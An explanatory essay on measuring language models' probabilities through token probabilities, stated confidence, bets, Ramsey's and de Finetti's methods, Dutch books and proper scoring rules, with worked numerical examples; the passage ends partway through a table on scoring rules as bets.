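# Eliciting calibrated probabilities from language models through betting and scoring

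## What does it mean for a language model to give a probability?

A probability can describe a physical process, such as how often a roulette wheel stops on red, or it can describe how sure someone is. Probability elicitation means getting a degree of certainty from a person or machine as a number that others can use and check. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have worked on the problem for a century, mostly with bets and with scoring rules, which grade a forecast once the outcome is known. In the 2020s researchers applied the same tools to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People act on what these programs write, so it matters whether a program's "90% sure" means anything.

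A person usually has one number to give. A language model yields at least four, by four different procedures, and they often disagree.

### One question, four numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example question "Who directed Fight Club?" The software might draw "David", add it to the text and then draw "Fincher". Each probability in this process is for a possible next token, which is not yet the probability that Fincher directed the film.

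Suppose a researcher wants a language model's probability for the true claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The most direct method is to ask the model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and read the probability that its output layer assigns to the token "yes". If that probability is 0.75, the researcher records 75%. Companies often withhold these token probabilities for their strongest models.

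Any chatbot will give a number when asked, and that number is its stated probability. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 commercial models this way, asking for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 on each question.

A researcher who doesn't trust a single reply can ask the model the same yes-or-no question 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and count the "yes" replies. If there are 95, the sample share is 95%.

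The last procedure is to offer a bet. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered models bets that gain r points if an event occurs and lose one point if it does not. For a bettor who gives the event probability p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is above 1/(r + 1). A bet is therefore worth taking above 20% when r = 4 and above 33.3% when r = 2. The researcher can estimate the model's probability by varying r until the model switches from refusing to accepting. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) starts with the probability and works out the stakes. A degree of belief of 0.6 makes it just acceptable to risk 6 euros to win 4, since 0.6 × 4 equals 0.4 × 6. Both calculations assume that the bettor decides solely by expected gain.

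### Why the numbers come apart

Token probability and sample share are close relatives. If the answer is a single token and the lottery is a plain one, the share of "yes" converges on the token probability as the samples pile up. But the user can loosen the lottery or tighten it with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every logit x before the conversion into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

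Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at a temperature (T) of 1. With no change to the network, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2, and near zero the model answers "yes" every time. Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens similarly distort the share of "yes" answers. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is T = 1, the usual value in training, with no tokens discarded. They add that even then nobody has given a positive reason why the share of answers should track a degree of confidence.

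There is reason to expect that the probabilities a model states will differ from how often it gives each answer when sampled. Someone who is 70% sure of rain, and has to answer yes or no, will say yes every time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. When the prompt asked for one flight destination at a time, the samples mostly repeated a single destination, but when it asked for a whole distribution, the model spread its probabilities over 34 or 35 destinations. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) also found that, in simulated choices, the probabilities a model stated differed from those implied by the choices it made.

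Language models can fail to sample outcomes at a stated probability even when explicitly asked to. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) told models the probability of a 1 and asked them to draw a 0 or a 1 with that probability. With one wording, the frequency of 1s from Llama-3.1-70B differed from the prescribed probability by about 25 percentage points on average, and the best of four wordings only halved that error. But the same model was good at rejecting wrong hypotheses about which coin had produced a set of flips.

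Token probabilities also have the weakness of depending on all the text that comes before. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer fixed and recomputed the probability of its tokens after different lead-ins. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The problem is worse when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many recent models do. The probability of "yes" then depends on reasoning that may already have concluded "yes". *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that handle both images and text had to reason and answer again with their previous answers still in view. After one such round, the probability of the answer was already close to 1.

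Stated probabilities vary with the reasoning too. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. They also found that weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt called the choice a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. This could be something like risk aversion, and the effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely.

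### Credence, calibration, accuracy and coherence

All four procedures are supposed to measure a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A credence is different from a belief about chances. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France differs from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. Similarly, someone can be completely certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Whether language models have credences at all is disputed, and their choices are important evidence on the question. Either way, the numbers can be good or bad in several ways, which people often confuse.

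A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. For example, if it gives 70% to each of 100 claims and about 70 of them are true, it is calibrated on those claims. A single forecast can't be calibrated in this sense. The claim about Fincher is either true or false, so its "frequency" can only be 0% or 100%, and no forecast in between could match it. If a model gives the claim 70% and it turns out to be true, that is hardly any evidence of miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) accordingly treats calibration as a property of a population of predictions.

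The accuracy of a probability is its closeness to the truth, although machine-learning papers mostly use "accuracy" to mean the share of questions answered correctly. One measure of this closeness is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are true. One forecaster knows only this base rate and gives every claim 70%. Another gives 90% to 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better average Brier score (0.17 against 0.21) because the second forecaster's probabilities distinguish more reliable claims from less reliable ones.

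This uninformative forecaster is a useful baseline for real models. On four-option questions, guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse, while the best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103.

A model's probabilities are coherent if together they obey the laws of probability. A model that gives 95% to "Quentin Tarantino directed Fight Club" and 5% to its negation is coherent but badly wrong. A model that gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation is incoherent, whether or not the claim is true. Calibration does not guarantee coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities to five claims and their negations: 60% to both the first claim and its negation, 40% to both the second claim and its negation, and, for each of the other three, 60% to the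 claim and 40% to the negation. If two of those last three claims are true, then three of the five statements at 60% are true, as are two of the five at 40%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these statements, but the first two pairs are incoherent because their probabilities add up to 120% and 80%.

### Measuring calibration error

Real forecasts rarely share one round value, so researchers sort them into bins of similar probability. They compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of claims that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of all N forecasts:

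$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true}_b - \text{average forecast}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here are 100 invented forecasts in three bins.

| Forecasts | Average forecast | True claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 30 | 60% | 18 | 60% | 0 |
| 20 | 30% | 9 | 45% | 0.15 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08. If the researcher puts all 100 forecasts in one bin, the average forecast is 69%, the share true is 67%, and the error falls to 0.02, because underconfidence in the low forecasts cancels some of the overconfidence in the high ones. The choice of bins affects the result, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify it. They add that a model can push this error toward zero by always predicting its overall rate of success, as the base-rate forecaster does.

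This measure can be used to compare the calibration of a model's different numbers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared token probabilities, answer frequencies across ten samples, stated percentages and hedging phrases in 23 open models, none of them large. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages, which clustered at multiples of five, were the worst. When the models had to answer without options, token probabilities were no longer better calibrated than hedging phrases.

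How well a model's token probabilities are calibrated depends a good deal on how developers train it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which rewards getting the token probabilities right. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checkers approve of, which rewards the answer and not the probability left on the alternatives. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this later training. In Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, the share of correct answers rose from 81.4% to 83.2%, while the calibration error of the token probabilities rose from 0.040 to 0.137. Accuracy and calibration error also rose in the other five models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also worsens calibration.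 In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it raised the average confidence of the smaller Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

The evidence conflicts on whether later training improves stated probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it made stated percentages worse in all six models, while Terranova and colleagues found that it improved them. The models in the first experiment had to rate all four options for each question, one at a time, so three in four ratings concerned a wrong answer, whereas those in the second rated only the answer they had picked. A model could easily be overconfident about wrong answers it is shown, yet get better at rating its own choice by learning to follow instructions. Neither result is much evidence about the largest current models.

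### Credence as the probability of assent

If the four numbers disagree, one way out is to declare that one of them is the credence. Hofweber and colleagues propose this for token probabilities. Their definition starts from the prompt "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all replies that assent ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and of all that dissent ("no", "never"). The credence in p is assent as a fraction of the two together:

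$$cr(p) = \frac{\text{assent}(p)}{\text{assent}(p) + \text{dissent}(p)}$$

If a model's assenting replies have probability 0.60, its dissenting replies 0.15, and evasions such as "As an AI language model I cannot..." the remaining 0.25, its credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. This definition applies to any proposition one can ask about. It also rightly leaves open whether the model's credences are coherent, since it does not require the credences in p and not-p to sum to 1.

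The main weakness of this definition is that it treats a disposition to answer as a credence. A model that had learned to lie would therefore count as believing its lies. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit and say they capture only "revealed belief".

Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it on other grounds. One is that it leaves out replies like "probably" and "perhaps", which express an attitude to the claim as much as "yes" does. Hofweber and colleagues exclude these hedged replies deliberately, so that one can later check whether a model's hedges match its credence. That is a fair reason, but if "probably" has probability 0.9, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04, the formula returns 0.6 based on only a tenth of the distribution. The other objection is harder to answer. A credence is supposed to attach to the proposition, however one phrases the question. But "Did Fincher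 direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing and can get different probabilities, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one wording.

However we define these numbers, their usefulness depends on whether they reflect something that guides the model, so that a model that writes 90% also bets and chooses as if it were 90% sure. It also depends on whether anyone can check the numbers against a fact. In the Fincher example, checking the credits is enough. It is much less clear what would count as checking a claim about an event that left no record, or about what a model believes.

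## How did Ramsey measure belief with bets?

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how to calculate a person's degree of belief from their choices. He described the method in *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931.

Ramsey held that the degree of a belief is the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. The person need never have occasion to act, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody swallows any. He thought it plainly false that a strong belief is a strong feeling, because people have hardly any feeling about what they take for granted. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He is sure that it will nourish him and not poison him, and he eats it without hesitation, but he feels nothing in particular about it.

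One of his examples involves no gambling. A walker at a crossroads takes the road that is probably right, then sees someone across the fields who would know. The surer the walker is, the shorter the detour worth making to ask. Let r be the value of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f the cost of the longest detour the walker would accept. Then the walker's degree of belief in being on the right road is

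$$p = 1 - \frac{f}{r - w}$$

If the right place is worth 10 units more than the wrong one, and the walker would accept a detour with a disadvantage of up to 3 units, p is 0.7. The formula works only if r, w and f are already numbers on a common scale. Most of Ramsey's technical work was on deriving such a scale from choices alone.

### Sound but inexact

The old way to measure a belief was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person would accept. Ramsey called this "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because the odds a person accepts depend on more than the belief. An extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, and some people enjoy the excitement of a bet while others hate it.

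Suppose someone with no other money values a sum by its square root and has a credence of 0.7 in some claim. A gamble pays £100 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The £100 has a value of 10, so the gamble has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, the same as the value of £49. This person would swap the gamble for £49, and a researcher who divided £49 by £100 would record a credence of 0.49 instead of 0.7.

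Small stakes help. If the same person had £10,000 in the bank, the swap would take about £69.95, because the square root is nearly a straight line over such a small range. But Ramsey objected that people can't be bothered to think when the stakes are very small.

### A scale of value from a coin toss

Ramsey measured value first and belief second. He assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected value according to their own beliefs and values. He knew that psychologists had discarded this theory, but he compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it is false. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, interprets Ramsey as needing the theory only for calm, deliberate choices.

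The procedure starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition that the subject believes to degree one half. Ramsey's term means that the subject doesn't care about the proposition for its own sake, and has nothing to do with morals. A coin landing heads is the usual example. Rain would be a bad choice if the prizes were a picnic and a cinema ticket, because rain changes what a picnic is worth.

To check that the subject's credence in heads is one half, the researcher offers two gambles: £100 if heads and nothing if tails, or nothing if heads and £100 if tails. Write u for value and h for the credence in heads. A subject who is indifferent between the gambles satisfies

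$$h\,u(100) + (1-h)\,u(0) = h\,u(0) + (1-h)\,u(100)$$

This simplifies to (2h − 1)(u(100) − u(0)) = 0. Since the subject does prefer £100 to nothing, h must be 0.5.

The coin can then be used to compare differences in value. Suppose the subject is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Both sides of each gamble have the same weight of one half, so the weights cancel:

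$$u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$$

If B and C are the same sum of money, that sum lies exactly halfway in value between A and D. The researcher can therefore fix two points on the scale at will and fill in the rest by finding sums that are as good as a coin toss. For the person who values money by its square root, the scale begins like this:

| Sum for certain | How the researcher places it | Value |
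|---|---|---|
| £0 | fixed at will | 0 |
| £100 | fixed at will | 10 |
| £25 | as good as a toss between £0 and £100 | 5 |
| £56.25 | as good as a toss between £25 and £100 | 7.5 |
| £39.06 | as good as a toss between £25 and £56.25 | 6.25 |
| £47.27 | as good as a toss between £39.06 and £56.25 | 6.875 |

Further tosses give amounts ever closer to £49, which has a value of 7. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, stresses that one half is the only probability used to build this scale. He and the philosopher Donald Davidson used the idea in experiments in the 1950s.

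With the scale in hand, any other credence takes one more comparison. Suppose the subject is indifferent between an outcome of value a for certain and a gamble that gives value b if p is true and c if it is false. Then a = P(p) × b + (1 − P(p)) × c, and so

$$P(p) = \frac{a - c}{b - c}$$

For the gamble on £100 or nothing, the sure £49 gives (7 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.7, whereas the money odds gave 0.49. The scale's zero and unit were arbitrary, as in degrees Celsius, but they cancel in a ratio of differences.

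Ramsey also required the answer to be the same whatever the prizes. If the gamble pays £64 when the claim is true and £4 when it is false, its expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which is the value of £38.44. His formula again gives (6.2 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.7. Using the amounts in pounds instead gives 0.57 this time, so a researcher could detect the error in the money odds by varying the stakes.

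### Running the procedure on a language model

A researcher could apply the same steps to a language model by offering it a choice between 100 points if David Fincher directed *Fight Club* (and none if he didn't) and 50 points for certain. If the model takes the gamble, the researcher raises the sure prize, and if it takes the sure prize, the researcher lowers it, by smaller and smaller amounts, until the choice switches. Because the software draws replies at random, the switching point has to be the sure prize at which the model takes each option about half the time, over many fresh conversations with the order of the options shuffled.

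Suppose a model can bet on a claim for 100 points or nothing, and it switches to sure points once it is offered 81. Its credence in the claim is 0.81 if it values points in proportion to their number, but 0.9 if it values them by their square root. A bet on a fair coin toss for the same stakes can show which is true. The model would switch at 50 sure points in the first case and 25 in the second.

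### De Finetti's betting quotients

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently developed a similar theory. Gillies reports that de Finetti had a complete account by April 1928 and was the first to publish, in 1930. Gillies bases his exposition largely on de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) and presents the measurement as a game. A psychologist wants to know Mr B's degree of belief in an event. Mr B names a number q, his betting quotient. After Mr B names q, the psychologist chooses a stake S, which may be positive or negative but must be small compared with Mr B's wealth. Mr B pays qS and gets S back if the event occurs. If S is negative, the payments are reversed, so Mr B is in effect selling the bet.

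Mr B must not know which side of the bet he will be on. Suppose his credence is 0.7. If he names 0.8, the psychologist can make him pay £8 for a bet on £10 that he thinks is worth £7. If he names 0.6, the psychologist can make him sell the same bet for £6. Only 0.7 protects him from both. If Mr B could guess the psychologist's choice, he would have a reason to name a different number, which is a weakness of the scheme. In one of his last papers, de Finetti wrote that betting belongs to "the Theory of Games" and that he had invented proper scoring rules for this reason.

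Gillies prefers de Finetti's early version, which used money and no scale of value. He can't see how anyone would compare the pleasure of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading, and he regards Ramsey's idea of having someone rank all possible worlds as fantasy. People can actually make a £1 bet on tomorrow's rain. Ramsey worried that people wouldn't take small bets seriously, but Gillies replies that a cooperative subject will think seriously about a stake that is still too small to hurt. De Finetti had his students name betting quotients for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in, who nearly always did best.

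### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each accepted at the bettor's own odds, that together lose money however things turn out. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example with prices of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, which fits a football match. For bets that pay £1, someone will pay 40p on a home win and 20p on a draw, and will sell a bet on "home win or draw" for 50p. An opponent takes all three offers. The bettor has now paid 60p and received 50p, and the payouts cancel:

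| Result | Bettor receives | Bettor pays out | Net, including the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | £1 | £1 | −10p |
| Draw | £1 | £1 | −10p |
| Away win | nothing | nothing | −10p |

The Ramsey–de Finetti theorem generalises this. It states that a set of betting quotients is safe from a Dutch book if and only if it satisfies the laws of probability. Take n events of which exactly one must occur, with quotients q₁ to qₙ, and let the opponent choose the same stake S on each. The opponent collects S(q₁ + ... + qₙ) and pays out S once, for a gain of

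$$S\,(q_1 + \dots + q_n - 1)$$

If the quotients add up to more than 1, the opponent is certain to win by choosing a positive S, and if they add up to less than 1, by choosing a negative S. Now suppose the quotients are all non-negative and add up to 1. Then the opponent's expected gain, calculated from the bettor's quotients, is zero for any choice of stakes. The opponent can't be sure of winning, because if the gain were positive in every case, its expected value would be positive too.

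The theorem also covers called-off bets, whose stakes are returned to both sides if a stated condition fails. In de Finetti's scheme, the quotient for such a bet measures the credence in an event given the condition. Suppose someone has a quotient of 0.5 for rain, 0.6 for a cancelled match given rain, and 0.4 for rain and a cancelled match together. The laws of probability require the third quotient to be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An opponent can sell this person a £1 bet on "rain and cancelled" for 40p, buy from them a £1 bet on a cancelled match for 60p that is called off if it stays dry, and buy a bet that pays 60p if it rains for 30p. The person starts 50p up but ends 10p down whatever happens, because they then collect £1 and pay out £1.60 if it rains and the match is cancelled, pay out 60p if it rains and the match goes ahead, or return the 60p from the called-off bet if it stays dry.

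### What a sure loss proves

The theorem is mathematical, so concluding that incoherent beliefs are irrational takes further argument. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* raises two difficulties. First, being open to exploitation is a practical misfortune. Someone could just as well reward people for incoherent beliefs, and nobody would think that this made the beliefs rational. Second, only someone who values bets by their expected payoff in money would accept all the bets, and real people don't value bets that way.

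The textbook repairs the argument by imagining a counterpart with the same beliefs who wants only money and always maximises expected value. This counterpart would buy the losing set of bets, which is irrational given that aim. The fault must lie in the beliefs, which the original person shares, because the counterpart's desires are odd but consistent and its way of choosing is sound. The textbook admits that each step can be challenged. Ramsey took a shorter route, holding that incoherent degrees of belief violate the laws of preference itself. In the football example, the separate bets on a home win and a draw together pay exactly what the single bet on "home win or draw" pays, but the bettor values the pair at 60p and the single bet at 50p. The real fault seems to be this inconsistent valuation of the same payoffs, rather than the 10p loss that results from it.

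Even if the argument succeeds, beliefs that are immune to Dutch books can still be badly wrong, like the 95% for Tarantino. The argument also doesn't show that a language model with incoherent stated probabilities would lose anything, because the model might write 40%, 20% and 50% and then decline to trade at those prices. Researchers can use a linear program to calculate from the numbers alone how much an opponent could win if the model did trade.

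### Do ethically neutral propositions exist?

Ramsey's scale requires at least one ethically neutral proposition, and Elliott argues that there may be none. Ramsey's own definition relied on Wittgenstein's theory that every proposition is built from independent "atomic" ones, which few philosophers now accept. A natural replacement is to call a proposition neutral if adding it or its negation to any other proposition compatible with both never changes that other proposition's value. A coin landing heads fails this test. Adding it to the proposition "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it doesn't and I get kicked in the shins" greatly changes the value, because heads guarantees the $100,000. A similar example can be built for any proposition that could be true or false, so none of them is neutral in this sense. A narrower definition, limited to the outcomes on offer, avoids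 this problem, but Elliott sees no good reason to assume that any proposition meets it either.

His repair drops neutrality altogether. Ramsey's test for a credence of one half swaps the same two prizes between heads and tails, while Elliott's uses different prizes of equal value. Suppose someone values a trip to the cinema on a wet day exactly as much as a picnic on a dry day, and a picnic on a wet day exactly as much as a dry day at the office, which is much worse. Let this person choose between two plans:

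- the cinema if it rains and the office if it doesn't
- a picnic whatever the weather

Each plan gives the good outcome in one kind of weather and the bad outcome in the other. A person who is indifferent between them must therefore have a credence of one half in rain, even though rain greatly affects the picnic. Elliott then builds the scale of value as Ramsey did, but substitutes equally good outcomes where Ramsey reused the same ones.

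This still assumes a lot, because it requires enough equally valued outcomes that differ over some even-odds event, and a sure outcome exactly as good as each gamble. But it is a much safer assumption than Ramsey's. The original difficulty is slight anyway in an experiment with cash and a coin. It is a bigger problem for Ramsey's hope of defining belief by the procedure, because someone for whom nothing was neutral would then have no degrees of belief.

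Elliott's version has another advantage for testing machines. Ramsey's definition presupposes that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out. Elliott's basic theorem doesn't require this, and it even allows a subject to prefer a bet on one claim to the same bet on a second claim that the first one implies. Elliott adds further conditions on preferences to rule these cases out. A researcher who omits them can use the measurement to test whether a subject is coherent, instead of assuming it.

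### Can choices separate belief from value?

A single choice can't separate belief from value. Someone who is indifferent between £49 and the gamble on £100 could have a credence of 0.49 if they value every pound equally, or 0.7 if they value money by its square root. Ramsey's coin tosses can distinguish these two people, but only if both maximise expected value.

A third person values every pound equally but dislikes uncertainty, and would give up £10 to avoid any gamble. To this person, a coin toss for £100 or nothing is as good as £40, and a toss between £40 and £100 is as good as £60. On a scale built from these comparisons, £60 lies three quarters of the way up. If the person's credence in a claim is 0.7, a gamble of £100 on it is worth £70 − £10 = £60, and the formula returns 0.75. A researcher who built the scale by comparing gambles only with other gambles would find that every pound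 counts equally, and would then get 0.6 from the same sure £60. Both answers are wrong, but the researcher could at least tell from the disagreement between them that the theory of choice doesn't fit.

Ramsey seems to have become less confident that his theory described people. In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of his essay and treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility. Suppes objects that Ramsey is too casual about how to identify a belief. Ramsey had compared beliefs to electric currents, which physicists studied through their effects before they knew what a current was. Suppes replies that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wasn't content to leave electricity as an unknown cause, and that nobody should be content to leave belief as one.

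### Can the offer change the belief?

Ramsey worried that proposing a bet might alter the opinion it was meant to measure, much as putting a charge into an electric field to measure it disturbs the field. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an extreme case. Someone is quite confident that "I will buy no bets today", but would be foolish to pay even 10p for a £1 bet on it, because buying the bet makes it false. The textbook therefore uses only bets on "stable" propositions, whose probability for the bettor doesn't depend on which bets they make.

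Ramsey's own method is no safer. He imagined convincing the subject that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty" and could therefore offer whole possible worlds as prizes. Elliott cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that this would drastically change the subject's beliefs before the measurement began. The philosopher Richard Bradley suggests asking people to choose as if the options were real. That is probably the best available reply, but it replaces an actual choice with a report about an imagined one.

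Part of the problem is easier with a language model because, unlike a person, it carries nothing over from earlier offers if the researcher makes each one in a new conversation. But the offer is still part of the prompt. A bet on who directed *Fight Club* may look like a trick question and lower the model's confidence in the obvious answer. A researcher can test for this by comparing the token probability of "Fincher" with and without the offer in the prompt.

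### A subject that owns nothing

Ramsey and de Finetti could assume that their subjects wanted the prizes. A language model in an ordinary conversation has no money and can't spend the points it wins. Bradley used "as if" choices to get round a practical difficulty, but every choice the model makes is of that kind. De Finetti's rule that stakes should be small relative to the subject's wealth also has no clear meaning. A model might still choose as though money had diminishing value, because it learned from the writing of people who value money that way. The coin tosses would detect this, but they wouldn't reveal whether the model was pursuing the prize or imitating a cautious human gambler.

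It is also hard to know what besides the payoffs influences a model's choices. Training may have made it tend to choose whatever sounds correct, agreeable or prudent. If it favours the option that sides with the accepted answer, its choices on *Fight Club* partly reflect the appeal of endorsing Fincher. This is Ramsey's problem of neutrality again, except that the attraction is to the option rather than the outcome. Elliott's repair would require pairs of outcomes that the model values equally, and a researcher could find those only if the model's preferences between guaranteed outcomes stayed the same when the wording changed.

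A researcher can test much of this by swapping the prizes between heads and tails, repeating the measurement at different stakes, and checking that a model which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A model that failed these checks would have no credence that Ramsey's method could measure. If it passed, a single number would predict its choices among such offers. The researcher would need to run other tasks, in which nobody mentions points or bets, to find out whether the same number predicts the model's choices there.

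## Why does a proper scoring rule reward an honest probability?

Ramsey's method needs many choices to measure one credence, and de Finetti's needs an opponent whose next move the bettor can't guess. With a scoring rule, the forecaster states only one probability, and a formula turns that probability and the outcome into a score. The hard part is finding a formula that makes the forecaster's actual credence the best number to state.

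In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, described weather forecasters "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to predict the weather. He proposed scoring probabilities by their squared error. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no events, researchers now often count only one of the two, which halves the score.

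A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect no better score than by reporting their actual credence. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952. Strictness matters because a rule that scores every report zero is proper but gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

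### Why squared error works and absolute error doesn't

Let p be the forecaster's credence and q the report. The Brier score, which counts as a loss, is (1 − q)² if the event occurs and q² if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore expects to lose

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)², since both expressions multiply out to p − 2pq + q². The forecaster's report can't change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain they are. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster expects the best score only by reporting p, which makes the rule strictly proper.

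Absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. A forecaster who believes p and reports q has an expected error of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p), which is a straight line in q. When p is above one half, the line slopes down to q = 1, so the forecaster minimizes the expected error by reporting 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a doctoral thesis, presents the same rule as a payment. A meteorologist who earns q if it rains and 1 − q if it doesn't maximizes expected earnings by reporting 100% for any credence above 50% and 0% for any credence below it.

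The table gives the expected loss for someone with a credence of 0.7. The last column is for the logarithmic score.

| Report | Brier score | Absolute error | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Absolute error can even favour incoherent credences. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball, from which someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a credence of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. Someone who gives every colour zero has a total error of only 1, although they are certain that no ball will be drawn. Under squared error, the person who gives each colour one third does better, with a total of 2/3 against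 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point to a recent scheme for training language models that still uses absolute error and is therefore not proper.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Negating it gives a loss of −ln q if the event occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The slope of the expected loss is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only at q = p, so this score is also strictly proper. Developers use it in pretraining to score a model's token probabilities.

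The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong has a logarithmic loss of 4.6. At 99.9% the loss is 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite, so one wrong forecast at 100% makes the average loss infinite, however many other forecasts it includes. The Brier losses in these three cases are 0.980, 0.998 and 1. A language model that answers in whole percentages can easily write 100%, and one training method that Tan and colleagues describe clips the logarithmic loss to keep it finite.

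Two strictly proper rules can therefore disagree about who is the better forecaster, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes. Suppose nine of ten claims are true. One forecaster gives 99.9% to all ten and another gives 70% to all ten. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, but the worse logarithmic loss, 0.69 against 0.44. Each rule still gives both forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors. Turning the scores back into bets is the easiest way to see where these penalties come from.

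### A score is a set of bets

Imagine ten tickets that each pay £1 if an event occurs. They cost 5p, 15p, 25p and so on up to 95p. The forecaster reports a probability and must buy every ticket priced below it. For a forecaster whose credence is 0.7, the possible reports have the following results.

| Report | Tickets | Total cost | Profit if it occurs | Profit if not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
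| 50% | 5 | £1.25 | £3.75 | −£1.25 | £2.25 |
| 70% | 7 | £2.45 | £4.55 | −£2.45 | £2.45 |
| 90% | 9 | £4.05 | £4.95 | −£4.05 | £2.25 |
| 100% | 10 | £5.00 | £5.00 | −£5.00 | £2.00 |

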